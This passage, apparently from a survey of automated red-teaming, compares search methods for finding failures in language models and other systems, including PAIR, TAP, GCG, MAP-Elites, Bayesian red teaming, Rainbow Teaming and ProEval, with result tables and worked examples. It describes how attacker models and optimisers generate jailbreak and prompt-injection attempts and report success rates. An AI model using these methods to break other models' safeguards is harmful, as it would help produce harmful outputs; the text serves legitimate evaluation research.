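The evidence that failures form regions is reasonable, though the regions differ greatly between models. Whether a search for the worst case misses them is a separate matter, and here Munshi and colleagues offer a direct comparison. They gave four other methods the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed the prompts that each one found on the same grid:

- Random sampling generates prompts without learning from the results.
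- GCG adjusts a string of characters at the end of a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, using the target model's internals where they are available.
- PAIR has an attacker model rewrite a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers.
- TAP does the same along several branches and drops the unpromising ones.

The last three are optimisers, since each is designed to make the answer more harmful. Coverage here means the share of the 625 cells that received at least one prompt, whether or not it caused a failure.

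| Method | Llama-3-8B: cells filled | Failing | Peak | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | Failing | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 (5%) | 30 | 1.00 | 5 (1%) | 3 | 0.97 |
| GCG | 45 (7%) | – | 1.00 | 217 (35%) | 0 | 0.50 |
| TAP | 261 (42%) | 255 | 1.00 | 160 (26%) | 68 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 384 (61%) | 291 | 1.00 | 395 (63%) | 73 | 1.00 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 (63%) | 370 | 1.00 | 227 (36%) | 146 | 1.00 |

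(The table omits the paper's count of failing cells for GCG on Llama-3-8B, because it is larger than the number of cells that GCG filled.)

On Llama-3-8B, all five methods reached the maximum score of 1.00, so peak severity, which depends on a single prompt, did not distinguish them. Random sampling matched MAP-Elites on this measure, although it reached 33 cells and MAP-Elites reached 394. In EI terms, all five searches ended with the same incumbent. Whichever method it used, a red team that reported only the incumbent would tell developers only that the model can fail badly, which even random prompts could show.

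The peak was no more informative on GPT-5-Mini. TAP, PAIR and MAP-Elites filled 188, 366 and 452 cells respectively, and all peaked at 0.50. The wider coverage is somewhat reassuring here, since finding nothing above 0.50 in 452 cells is stronger evidence of safety than finding nothing above it in 188.

PAIR tries to produce a harmful answer and has no reward for variety, yet it filled only ten fewer cells than MAP-Elites on Llama-3-8B and 168 more on GPT-OSS-20B. It did so even though the grid favours MAP-Elites, half of whose alterations are designed to move prompts along the two axes that define coverage. These results therefore don't show that optimisers stay in one part of the map. An attacker model that keeps rewriting a failed request may well try role-play, hypotheticals and claims of authority, and so spread across the map.

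PAIR was weaker at finding failures in the cells it reached. On GPT-OSS-20B, 18% of its filled cells failed, compared with 64% for MAP-Elites, and it found half as many failing cells in total. This is probably partly because MAP-Elites keeps the best prompt from every cell as a possible starting point, even if its score is poor, and so keeps trying to raise that score. MAP-Elites also spread the same number of queries over fewer cells, about 66 per cell compared with 38 for PAIR, and more attempts produce higher maximum scores.

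PAIR's extra 168 cells show that prompts can reach parts of the GPT-OSS-20B grid that MAP-Elites left empty. This casts doubt on Munshi and colleagues' suggestion that MAP-Elites left large parts of the grid empty because the model has a complex landscape. A prompt's coordinates come from its wording, whichever model answers it, so random sampling should fill about the same number of cells for every target. But it filled 33 for Llama-3-8B, 31 for GPT-5-Mini and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. Something other than the target's behaviour affects these coverage figures, so a gap of ten cells between two methods means little.

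The comparison did not include EI or any level-set search. PAIR and TAP search for the worst case by rewriting text, without a Gaussian process or any measure of uncertainty. EI's search might have spread out more or less than theirs.

### Clustered failures in a parking system

Engineers who test software have studied the same question more cleanly, because they used systems small enough that they could find nearly all the failures in advance. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) studied searches that optimize for several kinds of severity at once, in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*

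One of the systems tested is an industrial automated valet, which parks a car without a driver. In each test, a simulated pedestrian steps out in front of the car. The test gets one score for how close the car came to the pedestrian and another for how fast it was going at that moment. One test dominates another if it is at least as bad on both scores and worse on one. Pareto optimisation looks for the tests that no other test dominates, which are the worst possible trade-offs between closeness and speed. These tests are called the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

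Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search for the Pareto front cannot cover the failure region, because the front has too few dimensions. With two scores, the failing results fill an area, while the front is at most a curve along its edge. With m scores, the region has m dimensions and the front has at most m − 1. Even a search that works well therefore converges on the edge and leaves the interior uncovered. With a single failure score, the front is one number, the maximum, which EI tries to find.

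The argument that searches for the worst case miss regions of failure has two gaps. It covers only where a search ends up, but a red team also keeps the failures it finds along the way. It also depends on the worst cases being a small fraction of the failures. On Llama-3-8B, the mean score was 0.93 out of 1.00, so most failing cells were at or near the maximum. When many inputs tie for worst, the worst cases can cover almost the whole region.

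To test the argument, Sorokin and colleagues needed a measure of how well a set of discovered failures represents all of them. They first ran the system on an even grid of inputs and recorded every failure as a reference set Z. If A is the set of failures that a search found, the Coverage Inverted Distance is

CID = (1/|Z|) Σ d(z, A), summed over every z in Z

where d(z, A) is the distance from the reference failure z to the nearest failure in A. Lower is better, and zero means that the search found every failure in the reference set. Finding a hundred more failures next to known ones barely changes it.

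For example, suppose the homework helper's reference set has 2 impossible problems and 15 cluttered ones. Problems in the same family are 0.1 apart, and the two families are 1.0 apart. A search that finds 20 other impossible problems has a CID of (2 × 0.1 + 15 × 1.0)/17 = 0.89. A search that finds one other problem from each family has a CID of 0.1, which is better, but a count of failures would rank it lower.

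Computing CID requires finding the failures first. For the parking system, with only three inputs (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking), the reference grid took 15,625 simulations and at least 43 hours. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Sorokin and colleagues recommend CID for comparing search methods on small systems rather than as a routine check on large ones. An even grid also weights all inputs equally.

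They compared random search with two standard Pareto methods. NSGA-II is a genetic algorithm, which breeds new tests from the most successful ones. OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidate tests towards good results. They also tried a version of NSGA-II with an extra reward for being far from earlier tests. Each method had 2,000 simulations per run and ten runs. These are the average CIDs for three definitions of failure, from the loosest to the strictest:

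| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random search had the lowest average CID in every row. Under the strictest definition, its lead over both versions of NSGA-II was small enough to be due to chance.

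In one run under the loosest definition of failure, for example, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. But NSGA-II's failures were close together, while random search's were spread across the whole failure region. Judging the methods by the number of failures would therefore favor NSGA-II, even though it mapped the region less well.

The second system was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The searches distorted images of the digit 5 by shifting points on its outline, and tried to make the network confident in a wrong answer while dimming the image. With 20 starting images and 1,000 tests per run, random search again covered the failures best, and its lead over each of the other three methods was statistically significant under every definition of failure.

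NSGA-II outperformed random search at the task it was designed for. On the parking system, it found its first failure after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations, depending on how failure was defined, while random search needed 5 to 10. A red team that only wants to know whether any failure exists would be right to prefer NSGA-II.

Random search did well partly because failures were fairly common. If 3.6% of inputs fail, 2,000 random tests will find about 71 failures, spread evenly. Its lead shrank as the definition of failure became stricter. If only one input in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would have a 2% chance of finding any failures, and an optimiser that found one corner of the region would map it better. Many failures of well-trained language models are rarer than those of the parking system. For example, the first scenarios Järviniemi and colleagues tried produced none.

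The experiment tests evolutionary and swarm search, so it bears on EI only by analogy. Like EI, those methods are designed to find worse failures, but they propose new tests near the best results so far and don't estimate uncertainty about untested cases. EI does, so with three inputs and 2,000 noise-free simulations it might well have spread its tests more widely than NSGA-II did.

### More failures from a narrower search

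In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) found a similar trade-off with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The actions were ways to disturb an input, and worse failures earned a higher reward. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the software chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation.

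The learned search found 499 failures, while random search found 33. It also concentrated on fewer options. The paper measures this with entropy, which is highest when a search uses all its options equally. Random search scored 6.92, close to the maximum of 6.97 bits for 125 options, and the learned search scored 5.69. If these scores are in bits, the learned search was about as concentrated as one that used 52 options equally. The learned search found more failures and had lower entropy than random search on all six models in the study, including two that summarise text and one that generates images.

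Sagar and colleagues count the lower entropy as a strength, because it shows that the search has settled on where failures are most likely. They are right if a team wants to fix the most common failure. But when they retrained the models on the failures they had found, the main weakness changed. BART, a summariser, had failed most when the software deleted a random word, but after retraining it failed most when the software repeated one. A team that knew only the original main weakness would not have known where to look next.

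They also report that Bayesian optimisation tended to get stuck in local optima when the number of possible actions was large. This is the closest of these results to a direct observation about EI, but they mention it only briefly and don't say whether the acquisition function or the model of the failures was at fault.

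## Can rewarding diversity fix Expected Improvement?

Rewarding diversity can stop an EI search from concentrating on one kind of failure, but it doesn't give the red team an estimate of what the search has missed. Lee and colleagues tried this approach in 2023 with Bayesian red teaming, the clearest use of EI on language models. Their method lowers the score of any input worded like the failures already found, then applies EI to the adjusted score.

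### How Bayesian red teaming works

The search first tests 50 random inputs from a pool, which may contain lines from recorded conversations or questions written by a language model. It fits a Gaussian process to their sentence embeddings and scores, then chooses further inputs in batches of ten. For chatbots, a classifier scores offensiveness from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure.

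The penalty is based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many words and short phrases a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each text in a set against all the others, so a low value means varied wording. The adjusted score is

J(x) = f(x) − λg(x)

where g(x) measures how much the wording of x overlaps with the failures found so far, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The software can calculate g(x) exactly without running the target model. The penalty therefore lowers the predicted mean to μ(x) − λg(x) and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, and the usual EI formula still applies.

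Lee and colleagues also changed the incumbent. In the present notation, the value to beat is

J⁺ = max over all tested xᵢ of [min(f(xᵢ), t) − λg(xᵢ)]

The min caps each earlier score at the threshold t, so a severe failure doesn't raise the score that later, moderate failures have to beat. For example, the untested neighbour of candidate B, the cluttered word problem, had an EI of about 8 × 10⁻¹² against an incumbent of 0.90. With the cap and no penalty, the value to beat falls to 0.50 and the neighbour's EI rises to 0.10.

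However, the cap also removes the effect that eventually moved ordinary EI away from the known peak. Candidate A, the near-certain failure with a predicted mean of 0.88, now has an EI of 0.38, compared with 0.12 for B. Further tests near A won't reduce its EI, because A remains almost certain to score well above 0.50. Without a penalty, the search would test every near-duplicate of A in the pool before it tried B.

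So the penalty has to move the search away from A, and whether it does depends on λ. Suppose the overlap in wording with earlier failures, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for the most distinctive earlier failure. With λ at 0.3, the EI is 0.29 for A and 0.20 for B, so the search stays near A. With λ at 0.6, the EI is 0.20 for A and 0.28 for B, so the search moves to B.

Lee and colleagues adjust λ during the search, so the user chooses a target Self-BLEU instead of λ. If the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far is above the target, the software raises λ by 1%, and if it is more than a point below, the software lowers λ by about as much. In a comparison with eight fixed values of λ, this version met its diversity target and found failures at a similar rate.

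A second version can also edit the inputs it selects by replacing up to three words, which lets the search leave the pool but keeps it close by. One Gaussian process predicts how high each input in the pool could score after editing, and another predicts the scores of the edited inputs.

### More failures with equally varied wording

Lee and colleagues tested chatbots, a text generator and an image generator. This table gives the share of queries that caused a failure in some of their experiments, with the Self-BLEU of those failures in brackets:

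| Target model and pool | Queries | Random choice | Fine-tuned generator | Bayesian, selecting | Bayesian, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-3B, machine-written questions | 20,000 | 0.8% (51.6) | 12.0% (58.9) | 10.3% (50.8) | 39.1% (48.6) |
| BlenderBot-3B, adversarial dialogues | 20,000 | 25.2% (42.1) | 52.6% (54.9) | 50.2% (40.7) | 65.2% (39.8) |
| "Marv", a GPT-3.5 chatbot, adversarial dialogues | 5,000 | 35.5% (42.1) | 57.4% (54.7) | 76.3% (37.7) | 82.8% (36.6) |
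| Stable Diffusion, machine-written prompts | 5,000 | 5.5% (53.1) | 47.9% (71.1) | 27.6% (52.4) | 71.3% (52.5) |

The fine-tuned generator is a language model trained on pool inputs that had caused failures. It had an unfair advantage, because finding those inputs meant running the target model on the whole pool first. The editing version still beat it in every row, and its wording was much less repetitive. When GPT-3 continued prompts, the selecting version raised the share of toxic continuations from 34% to 51% within 10,000 queries.

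In the chatbot experiments, Lee and colleagues set the diversity target for the selecting version just 0.1 below the Self-BLEU of random choice, so the two Self-BLEU figures were bound to be close. The results show that an EI search can find far more failures than random choice without becoming more repetitive, but not how widely the search could have spread with a stricter target.

The success rate also doesn't measure the share of existing failures that the search found, but that share can be estimated from the random baseline. BlenderBot-3B failed on 0.8% of a random sample of the machine-written questions, so the pool of a million held about 8,000 failures. The selecting version found about 2,060 of them, or roughly a quarter. On a pool of 63,000 lines from a set called Empathetic Dialogues, its success rate was only 7.0%, and random choice found failures 2.8% of the time. That implies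 about 1,760 failures in the pool, of which the search found about 1,400, or 80%, a much larger share despite the lower success rate. A red team that ran only the Bayesian search would have had no simple way of knowing this.

These counts also depend on the classifier. Lee and colleagues asked people to check 500 tests from one search with the editing version. The classifier had flagged 224 of them as failures, and people agreed about 131 (58%), so about two in five of the flagged failures were doubtful. People also flagged 55 tests that the classifier had passed. Agreement was only 28% for the fine-tuned generator, so Bayesian red teaming was not exploiting the classifier's mistakes more than other methods did.

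### Different words, same cause

A penalty on similar wording helps a red team to the extent that differently worded failures have different causes. Suppose the homework helper gives a confident wrong number for all three of these problems:

1. A man has four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many one-metre planks can he cut?
2. A man has four planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many years old is he?
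3. A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. What is the captain's age?

In the first problem, the helper divides the total length by one metre without allowing for offcuts that can't be joined. In the other two, it calculates an answer from numbers that have nothing to do with the question. Teaching it to recognise unanswerable questions would fix its errors on the second and third problems but not the first.

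Grouping the problems by wording gives the opposite result. Twelve of the fifteen words in the second problem also appear in the first, while only two of the thirteen words in the third appear in the second. If the search has found the second problem, the penalty will steer it away from the first, which has a different cause, and towards the third, which has the same cause as the second.

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar problem on real adversarial prompts. It compared sets that put many harmful topics into one template with sets that used many templates for a single topic. On a scale where 100 would mean no overlap, average word-level diversity was 1.1 to 3.7 for the many-topic sets and 2.7 to 8.6 for the single-topic sets. Diversity measured with sentence embeddings followed the same pattern, at 21 to 27 for many topics and 26 to 50 for one.

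Ding and colleagues therefore propose measuring diversity with the internal representations of a safety classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer. With one such classifier, the many-topic sets scored 11 to 15, against 3 to 5 for the other sets. With two other classifiers, the ranges overlapped. A better embedding can evidently help, but choosing one requires knowing in advance which differences matter. Failures can also differ in topic but share a cause, like the second and third homework problems, which are about carpentry and shipping.

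Researchers still often measure diversity by wording. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) defines its basic diversity score as 1 minus Self-BLEU, calculated on single words, and adds two distances based on embeddings. Huang and colleagues regard the Self-BLEU penalty in Bayesian red teaming as a heuristic that artificially forces diversity on what is still an optimisation method.

### A diverse set can cover little

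Even a perfect measure of difference wouldn't settle how much a search has covered. Diversity describes how much the failures on a list differ from one another. Coverage compares the list with everything that could have been on it. If S is the set of failures found and F the failure region, one way to define coverage is

coverage = ∫_F 1{d(x, S) ≤ r} p(x) dx / ∫_F p(x) dx

where d(x, S) is the distance from x to the nearest failure found, r is how close counts as close enough, and p is the input weighting. This is the share of the failure region that lies near a known failure. The denominator is the extent, which a red team can't read off its list.

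Average distance and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose there are five kinds of failure, at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. A search that finds only the kinds at 0 and 4 has an average distance of 4 between its failures. A search that finds all five has an average distance of only 2. A red team that judged the searches by average distance would prefer the one that missed three kinds.

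*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about attacker models trained by reinforcement learning. Once such a model finds a few prompts that work, training reinforces them, so it keeps producing them. Making its output more random adds variety, but a small set of dissimilar prompts may still leave out most of the prompts that cause failures.

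Their remedy is to reward the attacker model for eliciting a toxic answer and add a bonus if its prompt differs, in both wording and embedding, from everything it has generated during training. Comparing each prompt with past ones is important because a model can be quite random and still repeat itself. On instruction-following models, the method produced more successful and more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also used an attacker of only 137 million parameters to find 196 prompts that drew answers rated as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid such answers.

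Some of those ratings look like mistakes by the judge. One answer, rated 94% likely to be toxic, politely told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model. This is strange but hardly toxic. A search that rewards novelty may find new ways to make the judge err as well as new ways to make the target fail.

Hong and colleagues argue for coverage but measure diversity, using Self-BLEU and embedding distances much like those in the reward. Their results show that the attacker model did what its reward encouraged, but not what share of LLaMA2's failures the 196 prompts represent, because nobody knows the total. The bonus weights also need tuning so that novelty doesn't overwhelm the search for failures, which is the same difficulty as choosing λ.

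### Choosing the categories first

A red team can measure coverage if it lists the categories in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and adapted MAP-Elites to keep the most effective prompt in each of the 100 cells. The search selects a cell before generating a prompt, and favours cells where the current prompt is weak. EI tends to favour areas where nearby tests have already scored high.

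A judge model compares two answers and picks the worse one instead of giving each a score. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this partly because a search that uses scores can get stuck at the maximum score. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Because the grid keeps the best attempts, these percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary prompts.

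A full grid can still contain little variety. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discarded new prompts that were too similar to the ones they came from. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures similarity among prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. One weakness that can be exploited in every risk category could fill much of the grid. It would be worth knowing about, but counting cells would make it look like dozens of separate failures.

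The fixed categories also limit what the search can reveal. If the homework helper's grid used subject and question length, unanswerable problems could appear in every cell, and the grid would not show their common cause. An axis for missing information would show it, but only a team that already suspected the cause would choose that axis.

Retraining gives another reason not to treat a full grid as a complete record of a model's failures. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on 1,200 prompts from 12 grids. On 300 prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting grid succeeded. The fine-tuning may have created some of these failures, and earlier searches may have missed others.

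More recent work reports coverage separately from success. *AutoPI* (2026) tests prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach an AI agent through material it reads. It defines coverage as the share of technique categories on a list that produced at least one success, so an attacker that breaks many scenarios with one technique gets a high success rate and low coverage. The paper also compares attackers at equal numbers of successes, because coverage grows with that number. It checks the results with a measure that doesn't use the list, since its method builds attacks from the same categories that the coverage score counts.

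*ASPIRE* (2026) sorts confirmed vulnerabilities by consequence, method and source. One of its measures, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. If the vulnerabilities are split evenly between two categories, that chance is about one half, whether the full list has two categories or 200. *ASPIRE* therefore adds an entropy measure that gives a search a lower score if it misses rare categories, though both measures still depend on somebody having thought of the categories.

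### Where the trade-off stood in 2026

Searches that reward only success still lose diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model in three separate runs while also updating the defending model. After 24 updates to the attacker, the average distance between attacks aimed at the same harmful request had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

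The narrowing was slow to appear, so a short trial could miss it. In two of the runs, variety first increased, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and none of the runs met Tava's criterion for reduced diversity at the first two checks. These checks used only 26 requests. The experiment confirmed the narrowing, but it did not test whether a diversity reward would fix it.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, tested a method that balances the two aims. An attacker model writes prompts from combinations of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that earlier researchers had collected. A small neural network estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and the uncertainty of that estimate. The search draws a random score from each prediction and tests the combination with the highest score. Like EI, this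 rule favours both promising and uncertain options, and a single setting controls how much uncertainty counts.

These are the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, compared with choosing combinations at random:

| Search | Successes | Different requests among them | Average similarity of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 876 | 864 | 0.146 |
| Adaptive, cautious setting | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.152 |
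| Adaptive, aggressive setting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.240 |

The cautious setting beat random choice on both counts with hardly any increase in similarity, so learning from results need not narrow a search. The aggressive setting produced almost three times as many successes as the cautious one, but from a fifth fewer requests. It would suit a team that wanted many examples of known weaknesses, and the cautious setting would suit one that wanted to find more weaknesses. Neither gives an estimate of how many of the 50,000 requests could succeed.

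Zymet and colleagues also report that their method succeeded on 93% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, against Llama-3-70B, and they quote a figure of 24% for Rainbow Teaming. The gap is large, but it concerns a fixed list of 400 requests, with up to 150 attempts at each, so it doesn't show which method would find more kinds of failure that nobody had listed.

Some methods seek breadth without any optimisation. Bloom, a pipeline that Anthropic has described, takes a description of a behaviour, generates varied scenarios that might bring it out, and reports how diverse they are. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) object that such methods can't adapt to the model under test, so few of their scenarios produce the behaviour. They kept Bloom's 100 scenarios for each behaviour and added optimisation within each one. Their version uses earlier scores to revise the conversation,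 and steers the target model towards answers that show the behaviour but are still plausible for that model.

Across four small models and eight behaviours, this produced stronger examples than plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. For one harmful behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B, the average rating rose from 51% to 100% with the same amount of compute. Revising the conversation alone reached 66%, so most of the gain came from steering the answers. Plain Bloom needed many more samples to reach the same level.

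Skapars and Manino argue that specific examples are more useful to developers than estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, because developers can inspect the examples and train on them. This is a good argument for a team about to retrain its model. But the 100% rating comes from steered answers, with the best of several attempts kept for each scenario. It shows that the model can fail in nearly all 100 scenarios. It doesn't show how often the unsteered model would fail in them, or what would happen in scenarios that Bloom never proposed.

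## What happened when level-set search was tried on generative models?

ProEval, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026, is the clearest attempt so far to search for a generative model's failure region with a level-set method. Huang and colleagues treat failure discovery as sampling from the set of inputs with f(x) ≥ t, whereas Bayesian red teaming looks for the highest adjusted score. On reasoning questions, their search found roughly three to four times as many failures as random sampling from the same pool. They did not compare it with EI or measure how accurately it recovered the failure region.

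### A prior built from other models' mistakes

With a generic prior, a Gaussian process needs its first tests to identify which questions are hard. Huang and colleagues avoid those tests by using results from other models. They collected the scores of 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Questions that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others.

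If N earlier models have answered the same questions, the prior mean for question j is mⱼ, the share of those models that failed it. The covariance between questions j and k is

k(xⱼ, xₖ) = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(yᵢₖ − mₖ)

where yᵢⱼ is model i's score on question j. Suppose five earlier models tried three of the homework problems from the previous section:

| Problem | Scores of the five models | Prior mean | Mean after the target fails the captain problem |
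|---|---|---|---|
| The captain's age | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The carpenter's age | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One-metre planks | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The same three models failed both age problems, so after one failure on the captain problem, the Gaussian process predicts a failure on the carpenter problem with certainty (ignoring noise). The prediction for the planks problem hardly changes, even though it shares most of its words with the carpenter problem. The covariance reflects a common cause that a comparison of wording would miss.

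But five models are too few to justify that certainty. If three of the five failed each of two unrelated questions, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the same three failed both. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in an estimated average score, but they note that the bound is informative only when earlier models outnumber questions. A developer with hundreds of saved training checkpoints might meet that condition.

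With this kind of prior, the search also can't find a failure that only the new model has. If every earlier model answered a question correctly, that question gets a mean and a variance of zero, and no result on any other question can change either value.

For questions without earlier results, Huang and colleagues use text embeddings, either unchanged or adjusted by a small neural network to fit past scores. All the failure-discovery experiments used one of these versions, so they did not test the shared-mistakes covariance in the example above.

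In tests, using results from a poorly chosen pair of source models raised the method's error in estimating an average score by up to 100 times. Huang and colleagues therefore group models by their pattern of mistakes and use only models from the target's group. If that group has fewer than three other models, the method gives no estimate, which happened in 17 of 78 experiments.

### Testing inside the probable failure region

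In the present notation, the acquisition function is

value(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

The search keeps the inputs whose chance of failure meets a threshold set by β and tests the most uncertain of them. The threshold is 50% at β = 0 and about 84% at β = −1.

With the threshold at 0.5, all three candidates from the earlier sections qualify at β = 0. Their values are 0.0025 for A, 0.0225 for B and 0.0100 for C, so the search tests B, as the SUR and RMILE rules did when B had nine neighbours. At β = −1, B falls to 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and C to 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, so only A qualifies and the search tests the near-certain failure that EI would have chosen. At β = 1, a barely explored problem with a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.30 also qualifies, and its value of 0.09 ranks it above all three. The choice of β can therefore make the search cautious or exploratory,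 but the paper doesn't report which β or threshold the experiments used.

The formula contains no incumbent, so a failure that scores 0.6 is worth as much as one that scores 0.9. Unlike the boundary rules, it also has no term for an input's distance from the threshold once the input has qualified. An input with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.16 would outrank B even though it is almost certain to fail. At β = 0, an input with a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has no value, despite a 47% chance of failing.

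At that setting, the search therefore spreads its tests through the region where it already predicts failures and never directly tests the questions it predicts are safe. If the prior wrongly predicts that the homework helper can handle cluttered problems, only unexpected results on similar questions can correct the error.

### Writing new questions from likely failures

Choosing from a fixed pool of questions can only reveal failures that the pool contains. In the generating version of their method, Huang and colleagues show a language model the few pool questions with the highest acquisition values, presenting them as questions that AI models have failed, and ask it to write a new one with the same pattern of reasoning. The generator also has to solve its own question, and they mark the target's answer against that solution.

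New questions written this way often copied the subject of the examples. If the examples were about counting apples, so were the new questions. A further version therefore clusters the pool into topics and chooses a topic separately from the examples, using a bandit algorithm. (A bandit algorithm divides trials among options whose rewards are unknown.) The one they use, UCB1, picks the topic with the highest value of

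rₛ + √(2 ln n / nₛ)

where rₛ is the failure rate so far on topic s, nₛ is the number of tests on that topic and n is the number of tests overall. Suppose that after 40 tests, shopping has produced 3 failures in 10 tests and carpentry none in 4. Shopping scores 0.30 + 0.86 = 1.16 and carpentry 0 + 1.36 = 1.36, so the next question will be about carpentry. With only 100 tests, the second term stays large and the bandit keeps moving between topics.

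The generator then applies the failure pattern in the examples to the chosen topic. Given the captain problem and the topic of carpentry, it might well write the question about the carpenter's age. Because the method changes the topic but keeps the cause of the failure, topic diversity is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses it has found.

### More failures, with mixed effects on diversity

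The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, set to answer deterministically, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. Each run had 100 tests. One set of experiments used GSM8K and the other StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

Huang and colleagues report ten runs per method, but every average failure rate in their main results ends in .0, .3 or .7, as it would with three runs of 100 tests. With three runs, a failure rate of 30% would have a standard error of at least 2.6 percentage points if the tests were independent, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference between methods.

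The ranges below cover the versions with raw and adjusted embeddings:

| How the search got its questions | StrategyQA: failure rate | Diversity | GSM8K: failure rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random choice | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, superlevel-set sampling | 46–48% | 0.51–0.54 | 28–30% | 0.55–0.58 |
| Generated, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| Generated, random topic | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
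| Generated, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| Generated from likely failures | 33.0–40.3% | 0.71–0.73 | 20.7–27.7% | 0.72–0.73 |
| Generated from likely failures, topic chosen by bandit | 26.0–33.0% | 0.73–0.74 | 20.7–31.3% | 0.73 |

Superlevel-set sampling from the fixed pools found 2.7 times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and about four times as many on GSM8K. It found its first failure after 3 or 4 tests, compared with about 9 for random choice on StrategyQA and 12 on GSM8K.

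The overall diversity score is half the topic entropy, which measures how evenly the questions spread over topics, plus a quarter of the embedding diversity, which measures how different their embeddings are. Both parts run from 0 to 1, so the score can't exceed 0.75, although Huang and colleagues say a score of 0.90 indicates a highly varied set. On StrategyQA, the embedding diversity fell from 1.00 for random choice to 0.71–0.75, but its small weight keeps most of that drop out of the overall score. A plain average of the two parts would be 0.84 for random choice and about 0.70 for superlevel-set sampling.

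It is also unclear whether these scores are based only on failures, because the embedding measure uses 100 questions per method, and random choice on GSM8K would have found only about 70 failures even in ten runs.

For generated questions, the most informative comparison is between random examples and examples chosen by the Gaussian process, because both use the same generator and nearly the same instructions. Replacing random examples with chosen ones raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 33.0–40.3% on StrategyQA and from 6.3% to 20.7–27.7% on GSM8K, while diversity fell by at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the Gaussian process had learned something about what makes questions hard for the target.

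Topic choice added much less. With raw embeddings, it cut the failure rate on StrategyQA from 40.3% to 26.0% and raised it on GSM8K from 27.7% to 31.3%. With adjusted embeddings, it changed neither rate. Its largest effect on diversity was an increase of 0.03. On StrategyQA, the bandit version did no better at causing failures than an unguided generator, which reached a failure rate of 30.3%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's 30.3% failure rate on unguided StrategyQA questions is odd, however. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other targets, Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, failed on only 20.5% of the unguided questions and GPT-5 on only 5.1%. Unguided questions don't depend on the target, so Gemini 2.5 Flash should have done better than Gemma on them. If the 30.3% is too high, guidance helped more on StrategyQA than the table suggests. On GPT-5, the bandit version with adjusted embeddings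 reached a failure rate of 18.9%, nearly four times the unguided rate.

### Are the generated failures real?

Because the generator supplies the reference answer, its mistakes can create false failures or hide real ones. The authors checked this by solving 80 randomly chosen generated questions themselves. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 of them (90%) correctly. The target had given the same wrong answer as Gemini to five of the other eight, so the experiment had counted those failures as successes. The target had given a different wrong answer to two, which the experiment had correctly counted as failures. On the last one, a yes-or-no question, the target's answer was right but its reasoning was flawed, and the experiment had counted it as a failure.

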